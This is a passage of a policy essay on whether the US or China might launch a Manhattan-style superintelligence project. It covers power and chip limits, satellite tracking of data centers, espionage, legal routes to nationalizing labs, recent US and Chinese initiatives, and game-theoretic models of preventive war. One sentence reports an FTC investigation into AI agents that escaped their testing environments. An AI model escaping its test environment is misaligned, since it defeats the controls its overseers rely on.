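Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City's average use of 5.7. This is probably the weakest number in their estimate. It implies about 270 watts per H100-equivalent, whereas Colossus 2 has capacity for about 850. At that rate the project would need 23 gigawatts. Newer chips will need less power. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, due in 2028, should need about 440 watts per H100-equivalent, which would bring the total down to 12 gigawatts. Berg and Ho seem to have reduced the power in line with the 40% utilization figure, but a chip still draws a good deal of power while waiting for data, and the site has to be able to supply the peak.

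No single site comes close to any of these figures. The largest in November 2026, Anthropic and Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, had 1.04 gigawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The largest under construction will have 2.26 gigawatts in 2028. Epoch AI found that the record computing capacity for one site has doubled every seven months. Even if that continued, one site would not hold 27 million H100-equivalents until early 2029. To move faster, a project would have to spread its training over many sites. It could then start with chips that already have power, so electricity would limit only its expansion.

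The grid slows expansion. Energy specialists told Harris and Harris that a large gas plant takes five to seven years to set up, but would take just over two without permitting and supply delays. Harris and Harris thought a determined government could quickly put 3–5 gigawatts of gas turbines on one site. Energy Department officials had told them in December 2024 that nobody could assemble more than one gigawatt in one place over the next couple of years. Two years later, the largest site has just passed one gigawatt, so the officials' forecast was more accurate, although the government never tried what Harris and Harris proposed.

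Companies already generate their own power with gas to get data centers running sooner. SpaceXAI installed gas turbines just across the Mississippi border to power Colossus 2 quickly, and at least three of the seven sites in OpenAI's Stargate program will have their own gas plants to avoid the wait for a grid connection, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. A government could exempt sites from environmental review and put its turbine orders at the front of the line, if it has the legal power to do so. But Harris and Harris found in 2025 that turbine manufacturers had already sold out, so every turbine the government took would come from someone else's project, quite possibly another American data center.

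Chips have a similar bottleneck. Harris and Harris calculate that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's AI chips, could produce about 11.5 million H100s a year at its Arizona factory if it made nothing else there. But a processor can't be used for AI until it is joined to its memory, a step called packaging, and nearly all packaging happens in Taiwan. The first large American packaging plant opens in 2028, with about a tenth of the capacity TSMC plans to have by then. In July the Federal Reserve (2026) called the memory these chips need, high-bandwidth memory, an increasingly binding constraint. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, dominate its production.

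Berg and Ho note that a war over Taiwan, one of the likelier reasons for Washington to start a crash program, would also cut off most of the new chips. The project would then have to rely on chips already in the country. There are now enough of them that this would be less of a handicap than it would have been in 2025.

### Experiments and people

Labs scale up training in stages. Engineers try new methods at small scale, then do what they call derisking runs to find out what breaks as the system grows. Berg and Ho suspect that such problems are part of why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more people than expected. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so going from Grok 4's size to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is hundreds of times larger, would compress nearly four years of growth into one step. Groves's habit of paying for several methods at once would help, because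 a rich project can test many designs in parallel. But it would still have to finish each small test before using the results to design a larger one.

Staff may be harder to find than chips. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at the leading American labs were born abroad, and that a "pretty high portion" are Chinese nationals. Harris and Harris want the project to vet everyone more thoroughly than for an ordinary Top Secret clearance, monitor their communications, inspect their phones and laptops, and move them to new sites far from any city. They admit that this would slow research and drive some people away, but they suspect that many of the best researchers would come anyway because they see the work as a calling.

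That is a guess, and people who agreed to discuss national security with them may be unusually sympathetic. I know of no survey that settles how many researchers would refuse to work for the state.

 

Excluding Chinese nationals would also be risky, because they would leave with everything they know and some might take it to labs in China. Los Alamos also had to decide whether to admit foreign scientists, and one of those it accepted, Klaus Fuchs, was a spy.

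### A Chinese project

China adds power plants much faster than the United States, as Chessen and Martell observed, but it has few chips. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the world's AI compute is in China. That share of the 2025 stock is about 2 million H100-equivalents, only slightly more than OpenAI alone used. Pooling would therefore matter more to China, because no Chinese lab could match the compute of the largest American labs without it.

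Chinese chips also require more power and money. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, uses 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about two and a half times as much power and money per unit of compute as Colossus 2. Memory is the tightest limit. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would still be only 11% of Nvidia's. Even if Beijing merged its labs, it would still be well behind in compute, so a Chinese project would depend heavily on better methods, whether its own or stolen.

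### What outsiders could see

Groves hid whole towns from the public, but nobody could hide a new data center today. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, all measured without secret sources. Epoch AI's researchers find candidates in news reports and company announcements, then study satellite pictures and building permits. Computers turn their electricity into heat, so the number and type of cooling units outside a building indicate how much power the machines inside can use. About 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true power capacity. The researchers think they are unlikely to have missed many larger sites.

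A government could order companies to stop publishing and local officials to seal the permits, but satellites would still show the building. That is why the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check. Rival countries could also use them to watch each other. Epoch AI measured Horinger from outside, and an intelligence agency with better satellites and informants in the power industry could presumably do so more accurately.

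A data center's purpose is much harder to observe than its size. A site looks the same from above whether it is used to answer customers' questions or to train a superintelligence, and a government could take over existing sites without adding any cooling units. But cloud customers would lose service, and public companies would have to explain large changes to their investors. Outsiders also track the chips themselves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains how its researchers use manufacturers' earnings reports and analysts' estimates to work out who holds them. The method leaves out smuggled chips, so it would miss a small diversion, but a diversion of several million chips would be hard to miss.

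A single training run is easier to hide. At 40% of top speed, about 15,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days using roughly 20 megawatts, well below the 100 megawatts at which Epoch AI generally starts tracking a site. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, treats Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring compute. Another user replied that the most capable Claude models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Both can be right. A government could conceal one run of that size, but a leading lab also needs compute for experiments, and the five largest labs each used at least 600,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A secret project small enough to escape notice would probably trail the leading labs or depend on research done in the open.

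The few hundred core researchers in Aschenbrenner's forecast are well known to one another, and their friends and competitors would notice if they all left San Francisco within a few months. Harris and Harris say they were hearing about labs' confidential training runs from acquaintances as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers.

### What spies could take

Harris and Harris consider all the leading American labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning by the Chinese Communist Party's intelligence services, and advise the US government to assume that China knows all the labs' algorithmic secrets. They add that China may know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government does, because American agencies do not spy on American companies.

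Readers can't check most of the evidence, because it comes largely from unnamed former officials, and because Harris and Harris redacted many passages. They also openly want the United States to win the race. A few of the cases they cite are public. A former Google engineer passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and Chinese hackers sent deceptive emails to OpenAI's staff. A former OpenAI researcher also told them that two security flaws together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable model, and that managers knew about the flaws but left them unfixed for months. This is good evidence that the labs, as they were in early 2025, could not keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, though it doesn't prove that every lab has been penetrated.

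A government could improve security, but slowly. Security specialists commonly grade AI sites on five levels, and the top one is meant to withstand the best-equipped states. One expert told Harris and Harris that even the fourth level would take a year and a half to two years, and that the fifth would almost certainly require new data centers. The chips may need new designs as well. A project launched in an emergency would therefore spend its first years in buildings that weren't designed to keep out spies. Many of the parts would come from China. Most American transformer substations, for example, contain Chinese-made components. The parts could be tampered with, and Chinese suppliers would realize from a sudden rush of orders that something large was under way.

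The measures that protect a project's secrets also make it more conspicuous. Harris and Harris recommend new construction in remote places, which satellites are good at finding, and intrusive vetting, which hundreds of people would have to undergo and some would fail. Washington could attract less attention by using ordinary offices and rented data centers, but the project's secrets would then be easier to steal.

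China would almost certainly learn of an American project early, probably while companies were still negotiating contracts and ordering equipment. The United States would probably notice a Chinese one too, although China publishes less and its companies might be easier to merge quietly. Neither could tell from satellite pictures how close the other was to superintelligence. To find out, it would need a spy inside the project, who would have to judge progress that the project's own researchers might disagree about. A rival could easily know enough to be frightened but have little idea how soon the project might succeed.

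## Whether a government would take control, and what Washington and Beijing have done

The United States already has enough money and chips for a national project, but private companies own nearly all of them. To run one, the government would have to persuade the companies to cooperate or take control of what they own. American law makes the milder forms of control fairly easy, but the stronger ones would need a new act of Congress.

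### Priority orders and pooled chips

The mildest form of control is for the government to have its orders filled first. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put defense orders ahead of all others, and the DX rating that the U.S.-China commission requested depends on this power. The Act also lets the government make loans and commit to buying a company's future output, which could give data center builders the long-term assurance they want. But Congress has to fund these loans and purchases, and it has to renew most of the Act every few years.

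Under a priority order, though, the government still has to pay, and a supplier can generally refuse a request for something it doesn't sell. A lab that sells access to its models might have to serve the Pentagon before other customers. It is much less clear that officials could make the lab hand over its weights or train a model to their specifications. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. He then moved to cut the company off from Pentagon business instead, so the legality of the threat was never tested.

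The same Act gives the president a broader power to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. A president could try to use it to make cloud companies give one training run the chips they now rent to thousands of customers. Presidents have rarely allocated anything this way since the Korean War. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, they must also find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that they can't meet defense needs otherwise without serious disruption. AI chips might well qualify, but the companies would probably sue.

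The Act also lets competitors make voluntary agreements for national defense, with some protection from antitrust suits. This is probably the easiest legal route to the "voluntary" merger that Aschenbrenner expects. The priority power excludes employment contracts, so a president could seize the use of a lab's chips but still lose the researchers who know what to do with them.

### Secrecy and ownership

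The executive branch can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. A lab's private research normally meets none of these conditions until the lab signs a government contract. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows officials to stop inventors from disclosing even privately funded work. But it operates through patent applications, and labs don't file those for training methods they keep as trade secrets.

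Congress made an exception for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about their design is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but a court might decide that it violated freedom of speech. The government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case in 1979 after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

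Outright ownership would be the hardest form of control to achieve. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled, 6 to 3, that he had no authority to do so. The Defense Production Act then let the government requisition some kinds of property, but Truman hadn't relied on that power, and Congress let it lapse in 1953. A president who wanted to take over an AI lab today would almost certainly need a new law.

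The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. Investors valued OpenAI alone at $500 billion in October 2025, about twice the yearly cost of Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized project. A minority stake is cheaper, and a company may agree to sell one. In August 2025 the government acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in return for subsidies it had already promised. But that stake doesn't let officials tell Intel's engineers what to build.

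A president acting alone could therefore get priority and perhaps some pooling, but merging the labs would require their consent or an act of Congress. That might hold even in wartime, since Truman lost his case during the Korean War. But a frightened Congress might pass such an act within weeks, as the pandemic spending suggests.

### Whether a takeover is inevitable

Aschenbrenner thinks the government will end up in charge of AGI. If AGI is the most powerful weapon ever built, he argues, no state will leave it to a startup, just as no state lets a private company keep its own hydrogen bombs. On this view, legal obstacles only affect the timing, because Congress will change the law once its members understand what the labs are building.

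The opposing argument is that a government takeover need not follow even if he is right that AI investment will keep growing enormously, that this will produce AGI, and that AGI will become essential to military power. Electricity also grew quickly and became essential to military power, since every tank and missile depends on it, but the US government never merged the power companies into a secret project. Governments became customers for electricity, as they did for steel, explosives, computing and the internet, and often they were not even the largest customers. Nuclear weapons are unusual in how much of the supply chain the government controls.

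A government can usually protect a weapon by guarding only the last few steps of making it. An enemy with plenty of electricity and aluminum still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. AGI might work the same way. A general model would be a raw input, like electricity, and the military would add its own secret data, tools and plans. Officials are good at keeping that kind of secret, and they could do so while the same model remained in civilian use.

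The disagreement therefore depends on how much someone has to add to a model to make a weapon. In 2024 they seemed to need to add quite a lot, and Aschenbrenner himself called models of the time "hobbled". He noted that GPT-4 solved about 2% of the problems on a test of real software tasks, but 14–23% when the company Cognition built an agent around it. That supports the electricity comparison, because much of the useful ability came from what Cognition added.

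This evidence is weaker now. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. A system that escapes a test by itself is closer to a finished weapon than electricity is. Model weights are also much easier to steal than a power grid. A spy who copied a general model would have the main component of every weapon that used it, even if the military kept its own additions secret.

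But this is mainly an argument for guarding the models, which doesn't require the government to own them or merge the labs. Lockheed Martin protects classified designs under government rules and remains a private company. A takeover becomes likely only if officials believe that one coordinated effort would reach superintelligence sooner, or that no private owner should have it. They could come to believe either, but the technology doesn't make that inevitable.

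### The nationalization dispute of 2026

Americans argued about nationalizing AI in 2026, mostly for reasons unrelated to winning a race. Adam Thierer, a critic of technology regulation, described the debate in June in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that calls for nationalization had revived after Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too powerful to release to the public immediately. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of each large AI company. Some senior Trump officials had reportedly held early talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or part of the profits.

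Thierer calls full government ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes or profit sharing "soft", and he opposes both. He argues that in a market, people learn which ideas work because many firms try different ones. If the government owned part of the industry, he argues, officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches to support. He would instead deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and general regulation.

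The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants hard nationalization without compensation. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), he describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs, who "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it". Some readers of an earlier column thought he was proposing a bailout, and one pointed out that France paid owners heavily when it nationalized industries in the 1980s. Ackerman considers this a matter of sovereignty and thinks the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies.

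It probably couldn't, because the Act's surviving powers concern orders, allocation and finance. Even if it could, the Constitution would require payment. Ackerman also reads too much into a bill that Anthropic drafted, which would let regulators block a model that threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. He treats this as permission to harm up to 50, but smaller harms could still be illegal without triggering emergency powers. His better evidence is a quote from an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. It is reasonable to ask why a private company should be allowed to take that risk.

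Thierer's argument is persuasive about AI as an industry, where competition probably does find good products faster than officials would. As in the disagreement about electricity, it is less persuasive to someone who shares Ackerman's view of AI as a weapon, since hardly anyone wants several companies competing to develop the best hydrogen bomb.

Ackerman wants to take a dangerous business away from its owners, and the stakes that Sanders and the Trump officials discussed are ways to share its profits. Neither Ackerman nor Sanders is arguing about a national project to build superintelligence first. Sanders also wants to stop the race altogether. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence and systems showing certain warning signs, and would pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed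 the bill, but it shows that a politician can want much more government control of AI without wanting a Manhattan Project.

### The Genesis Mission

Officials in Washington have used the name for some time. On February 28, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited Oak Ridge, where the wartime project enriched its uranium, and called for a "Manhattan Project 2", according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. He said the United States had to win this race as it had won the first. The concrete plan he announced that day was for the department to promote nuclear energy at Oak Ridge, mainly to power AI, according to WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*. He was also there to open a session at which more than 1,000 department scientists and OpenAI employees worked together, according to the Department of Energy's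 *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025).

The idea became policy nine months later. President Trump's executive order of November 24, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and put the Energy Department in charge. The department was to combine its supercomputers, cloud computing and the government's huge collection of scientific data in one platform, then use it to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. Trump gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 problems worth solving, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and chips, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

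Neither AGI nor superintelligence appears in the order. Trump did say that the country was in a race for dominance in AI, and that the mission would speed up AI development as well as its use. But the mission's stated purpose is to apply AI to science, with the goal of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade. Much of the work also depends on money appropriated by Congress.

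The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. A Senate draft from November 2026 would provide at most about $468 million for Genesis work, an amount that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invest in about six hours.

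Federal agencies have also committed more than $5 billion to the mission, and companies have promised $2.5 billion, mostly as computing time and access to their models. Even if all of this were spent in a single year, its share of national income would be only about 6% of the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. Darío Gil, the official who runs the mission, told Wilkinson that it was "limited by funding" and said, "I have no bigger priority in my life than Congress". Vannevar Bush got $400 million, about 0.24% of American output in 1942, by persuading one man. The White House's rejected request for $1.2 billion is about 0.004% of output today, so Bush got about sixty times as much relative to the size of the economy.

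The mission's results so far are those of a large science program. By October 2026 it had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2026). One team plans to simulate up to a billion scenarios for the electric grid in a day, and another will apply AI to designing, licensing and running nuclear plants. The department also brought a new supercomputer, Lux, online at Oak Ridge in under a year. In October it announced another $159 million in awards (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026). In an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputed reports that his office is taking this money from other research.

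Genesis could still help a later national project. It has given the department experience working with the labs, and about 70 organizations have joined its consortium. But the companies lend Genesis a small part of their computing power and keep control of the rest.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed a one-page accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to keep "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and the companies are supposed to keep their AI from hacking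 other systems "in unintended ways", according to *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (New Vision, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties or timeline.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote the draft. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that he began thinking about it at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before, then circulated a text among the other executives. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) notes that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the White House lunch, but their companies did not sign. Those two companies own a large share of the country's AI chips. If they can decline a page of voluntary promises without penalty, the government is far from making them give up their data centers.

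The administration doesn't seem to want that. Vice President JD Vance said the same day that it preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology and said the country was "leading by a lot". If the administration believes American companies are winning, it has little reason to take them over. However, the signatories agreed that it might make sense to turn their promises into law over time.

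Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and he has ordered federal agencies to do the same. The Force is meant to coordinate the government's work on AI and consult companies, consumers, religious organizations and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other leaders are the chairman of the FTC, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the government's personnel office. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

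When Trump announced the Force, it had no budget or legal authority, so it could not have bought chips. But it brings the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon, the Treasury and the antitrust authorities into one group that reports to the president, and Washington would want them to work together if it ever started a national project. For now, their relationships with the labs differ. The FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, for example, opened the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic.

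The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has not pushed for anything larger. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published in November, does not call for an AGI program, but its contents include a chapter titled "China's Bid to Control the AI Stack from Wafer to Weights". (The "stack" is everything AI needs, from chips to finished models.) Two years after the commissioners recommended a Manhattan Project, Washington uses the name but has adopted very little of what they proposed.

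### What China has done

The Chinese government has planned for AI longer than the American one has. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The science ministry then chose competing companies to lead in particular fields, including Baidu for self-driving cars and Tencent for medical imaging, but did not try to merge them.

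Later plans have focused on getting people to use AI. Under the "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025, the State Council wants AI agents and smart devices to reach over 70% of their potential users by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. It also wants AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Serving hundreds of millions of users takes a lot of computing power, so a government trying to concentrate its chips on one huge training run probably wouldn't set such a target.

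China comes closer to pooling computing power with a program that builds data centers in its western provinces and connects them to customers in the east. The program began in 2022 and includes eight regional hubs. Its current purpose is to use cheap land and electricity and to share capacity among many customers, but it could also help the government find and redirect computing power in an emergency.

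China's AI spending is hard to total because ministries, provinces, state banks and private companies all contribute. Matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of national income would take roughly 560 billion yuan a year. A national AI investment fund created in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan in total. The state-owned Bank of China promised the AI industry at least a trillion yuan of financing over five years, about a third of the required amount each year, but it will spread that money over many companies and expects to get most of it back.

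| Effort | Did the government start it? | Does it pool companies' AI resources? | Does it reach 0.4% of national income a year? | Is it meant to build superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Yes | No, companies donate a little | No, 6% of that at most | No |
| White House accord | Partly, Zuckerberg drafted it | No | No, it has no funding | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Yes | No | No, it had no budget at launch | No |
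| China's AI Plus | Yes | No | Unclear | No |

### Whether China is racing

Several Western researchers think Americans have misjudged China's aims. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that there is little evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence and that American claims of a race could help start one. In April, at a congressional committee hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", Chan (2026) testified that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". His testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, says they want to use AI throughout the economy and are working on everything this requires, from chips to applications.

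Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* goes further, suggesting that Chinese leaders may see an advantage in sharing what they learn. These judgments aren't fully independent, since Chan also works at Brookings, but they fit the Chinese government's published plans.

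Public statements by Chinese leaders mostly fit them too. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should be strongly oriented toward applications. At Davos that January, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car and said that nobody can step on the accelerator with confidence if the brakes aren't under control. These remarks are weak evidence, though, because governments often say reassuring things about technologies they are racing to build.

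There is also some evidence of Chinese interest in AGI. The Politburo called for attention to the development of general AI in April 2023, and the city of Beijing published measures to promote it the following month. Chinese companies are much more open than the government about their ambitions. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described AGI as his company's goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was only a beginning and the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI over three years.

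A company's goal is not necessarily its government's. OpenAI has wanted to build AGI since its founding, but Washington still has no project to do so. Beijing could turn a corporate effort into a national one more easily. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's initial public offering, which would have been the largest ever, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant had no prospect of a court overruling the government, as the US Supreme Court did after President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952.

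China's shortage of chips could explain its behavior just as well as a lack of interest could. A government that wanted superintelligence but had a tenth of the world's AI compute might also emphasize efficiency, practical uses and building its own chips, because it couldn't win a race to do the largest training runs. Brookings itself attributes the Chinese approach partly to constraints on industry. If the shortage eased, China would keep its focus on applications only if it actually preferred them.

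But some of what China does would be hard to explain if it were secretly racing. Its leading labs publish the weights of many of their best models, which gives rivals their work for free. The government has also let the labs compete for customers, even though China would gain more than the United States from pooling its labs' chips. Beijing is very probably not running a national project today. It is much less certain whether Beijing wants superintelligence, and it may not have decided.

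Beijing could quickly decide to take control if it thought Washington had. Chinese officials have heard a US cabinet secretary announce a second Manhattan Project and a US president name a Super Intelligence Force. The budgets show only a modest science program and a committee, but an intelligence service has to consider that the real effort might be somewhere else. In 1942 the Americans similarly overestimated Germany's atomic bomb program.

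## Why a state might refuse a rival's demand to stop

China might discover an American project to build superintelligence and demand that Washington stop it, or Washington might make the same demand of Beijing. A war between them would be ruinous, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer. But even sensible, well-informed governments could fail to reach one, because it would depend on promises that neither had good reason to believe.

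### Bargaining before a shift in power

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, describes an imaginary country, Strongland, that has an 80% chance of defeating its neighbor, Weakville. Both would be better off if they gave Strongland about 80% of what they are disputing and avoided the losses of war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why real states don't always make such deals.

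One reason a state might refuse is private information. Each government knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has reason to exaggerate both. AI could make this worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so both sides might go to war expecting to win.

Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once it is stronger. A leading state might sincerely offer generous terms while it is still building superintelligence. Once it has finished, it can demand terms that favor it more, and no court will stop it. The weaker state can foresee this and may prefer a preventive attack while it still has a decent chance of winning.

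The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 2006 that several kinds of commitment problem arise from a large and rapid shift in power. The bargain itself can cause the shift if the states are bargaining over a source of power, such as a fortified hill. Superintelligence would be an extreme case. A leading state that gave up its project would have less to bargain with the next time, so it has its own reason to distrust the weaker state's promises. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might one day help governments make binding commitments, but the two states would need such a commitment before AGI existed.

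### When the weaker state would rather fight

A short calculation shows when fear of decline is strong enough to cause a war. Two states are dividing a prize worth 1 each year, which could stand for territory, trade or influence. Both value next year's prize at a fraction d of this year's. If the weaker state fights now, it has a chance p of winning the whole prize permanently, but it loses c a year because of the war. If it waits until its rival has superintelligence, its chance of winning falls to q, and the rival would lose k a year because of a war.

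Fighting now is worth p − c every year, which adds up to (p − c) / (1 − d).

If the weaker state keeps the peace, the most its rival can offer this year is the whole prize, 1. From next year the rival could get 1 − q − k a year by fighting, so it won't settle for less, and the weaker state can't hope for more than q + k. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + d(q + k) / (1 − d). Multiplying both totals by 1 − d gives the condition for war:

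p − c > (1 − d) + d(q + k)

Suppose two states are evenly matched today (p = 0.5), but one expects its chance of winning a war to fall to one in twenty (q = 0.05). Let d be 0.9 and each side's loss from fighting be 0.1. The left side is then 0.40 and the right side is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.235, so the declining state prefers war. It would settle for a steady 40% of the prize, and the rival would agree to that today, since war now would leave the rival with only 40% too. But the rival would have no reason to keep giving up 40% once it had superintelligence.

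If both costs rise to 0.45, as they might with nuclear weapons, the left side falls to 0.05, the right side rises to 0.55, and the weaker state keeps the peace. It would keep the peace even if superintelligence would later let its rival fight at no cost (k = 0), because the right side would then be 0.145, still more than 0.05. A nuclear-armed state might therefore accept a terrible future because fighting now would be worse.

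With the same shift in power, war stops being worthwhile once each side's costs exceed about 0.19. If costs stay at 0.1, the weaker state could accept a fall in its chances from 50% to 25%, but not to 20%. This suggests that it would tolerate a modest advantage for the leading state, but might not tolerate a strategic monopoly.

The calculation treats war as a single, decisive event. Bombing a few data centers wouldn't win the prize permanently and might delay the project by only a year or two, but it might also do much less damage than a full war. A government that thought it could keep such a strike limited might attack even though it would never choose a nuclear war.

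### The leading state's choice

The leading state has to decide whether the danger of losing control of a superintelligence is worse than the danger of stopping. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and regards Chinese domination as no better than loss of control. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. If the chance of a Chinese superintelligence fell to 5%, the same government would stop.

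That example leaves out the rival's threat. Here is one that includes it, with purely illustrative numbers. The leading state scores 1 if it builds superintelligence and controls it, 0.7 if both states stop and keep their word, and 0.2 if the rival attacks and wrecks the project. It scores 0 if it loses control, or if it stops and the rival cheats and gets there first. Then:

Value of continuing = (chance of attack × 0.2) + (chance of no attack × chance of keeping control)

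Value of stopping = chance that the rival does not cheat × 0.7

| Chance of attack | Chance of loss of control | Chance that the rival cheats | Value of continuing | Value of stopping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 30% | 0.83 | 0.49 | Refuse |
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.48 | 0.49 | Stop, barely |
| 10% | 50% | 30% | 0.47 | 0.49 | Stop, barely |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 0.83 | 0.70 | Refuse |
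| 30% | 20% | 5% | 0.62 | 0.67 | Stop |
| 90% | 10% | 70% | 0.27 | 0.21 | Refuse |

In the first row, the leading state refuses by a wide margin. To change its mind with threats alone, the rival would have to make an attack about 60% likely. Fear of losing control would be enough by itself only if the state put the chance of that at about 50%, up from 10%. Perfect verification alone wouldn't be enough, because this government values winning a good deal more than a mutual stop. But moderate changes to all three chances persuade it, as the fifth row shows. In that row, it would refuse again if any one of the three returned to its starting value.

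In the last row, an attack is almost certain, but the leading state still refuses because it expects the rival to exploit its compliance. This case matters most to anyone planning to make a demand. The economist Thomas Schelling made the general point in the 1960s that a threat to shoot if someone takes another step works only if that person believes you won't shoot if they stop. A rival that makes its threats more frightening without making its promises more believable may still fail to stop the leading state. It can even make compliance less likely if its preparations for an attack look like preparations to exploit a pause.

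The same reasoning applies if China is ahead. Beijing would know that American companies have far more computing power and might overtake it soon after a pause ended. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, advises American officials to rehearse when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. This advice is sensible from an American point of view, but it would make Beijing less likely to believe an American promise not to exploit a Chinese pause. Americans who would reject a Chinese ultimatum because they distrust such promises should expect Beijing to do the same.

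### How large the shift in power would be

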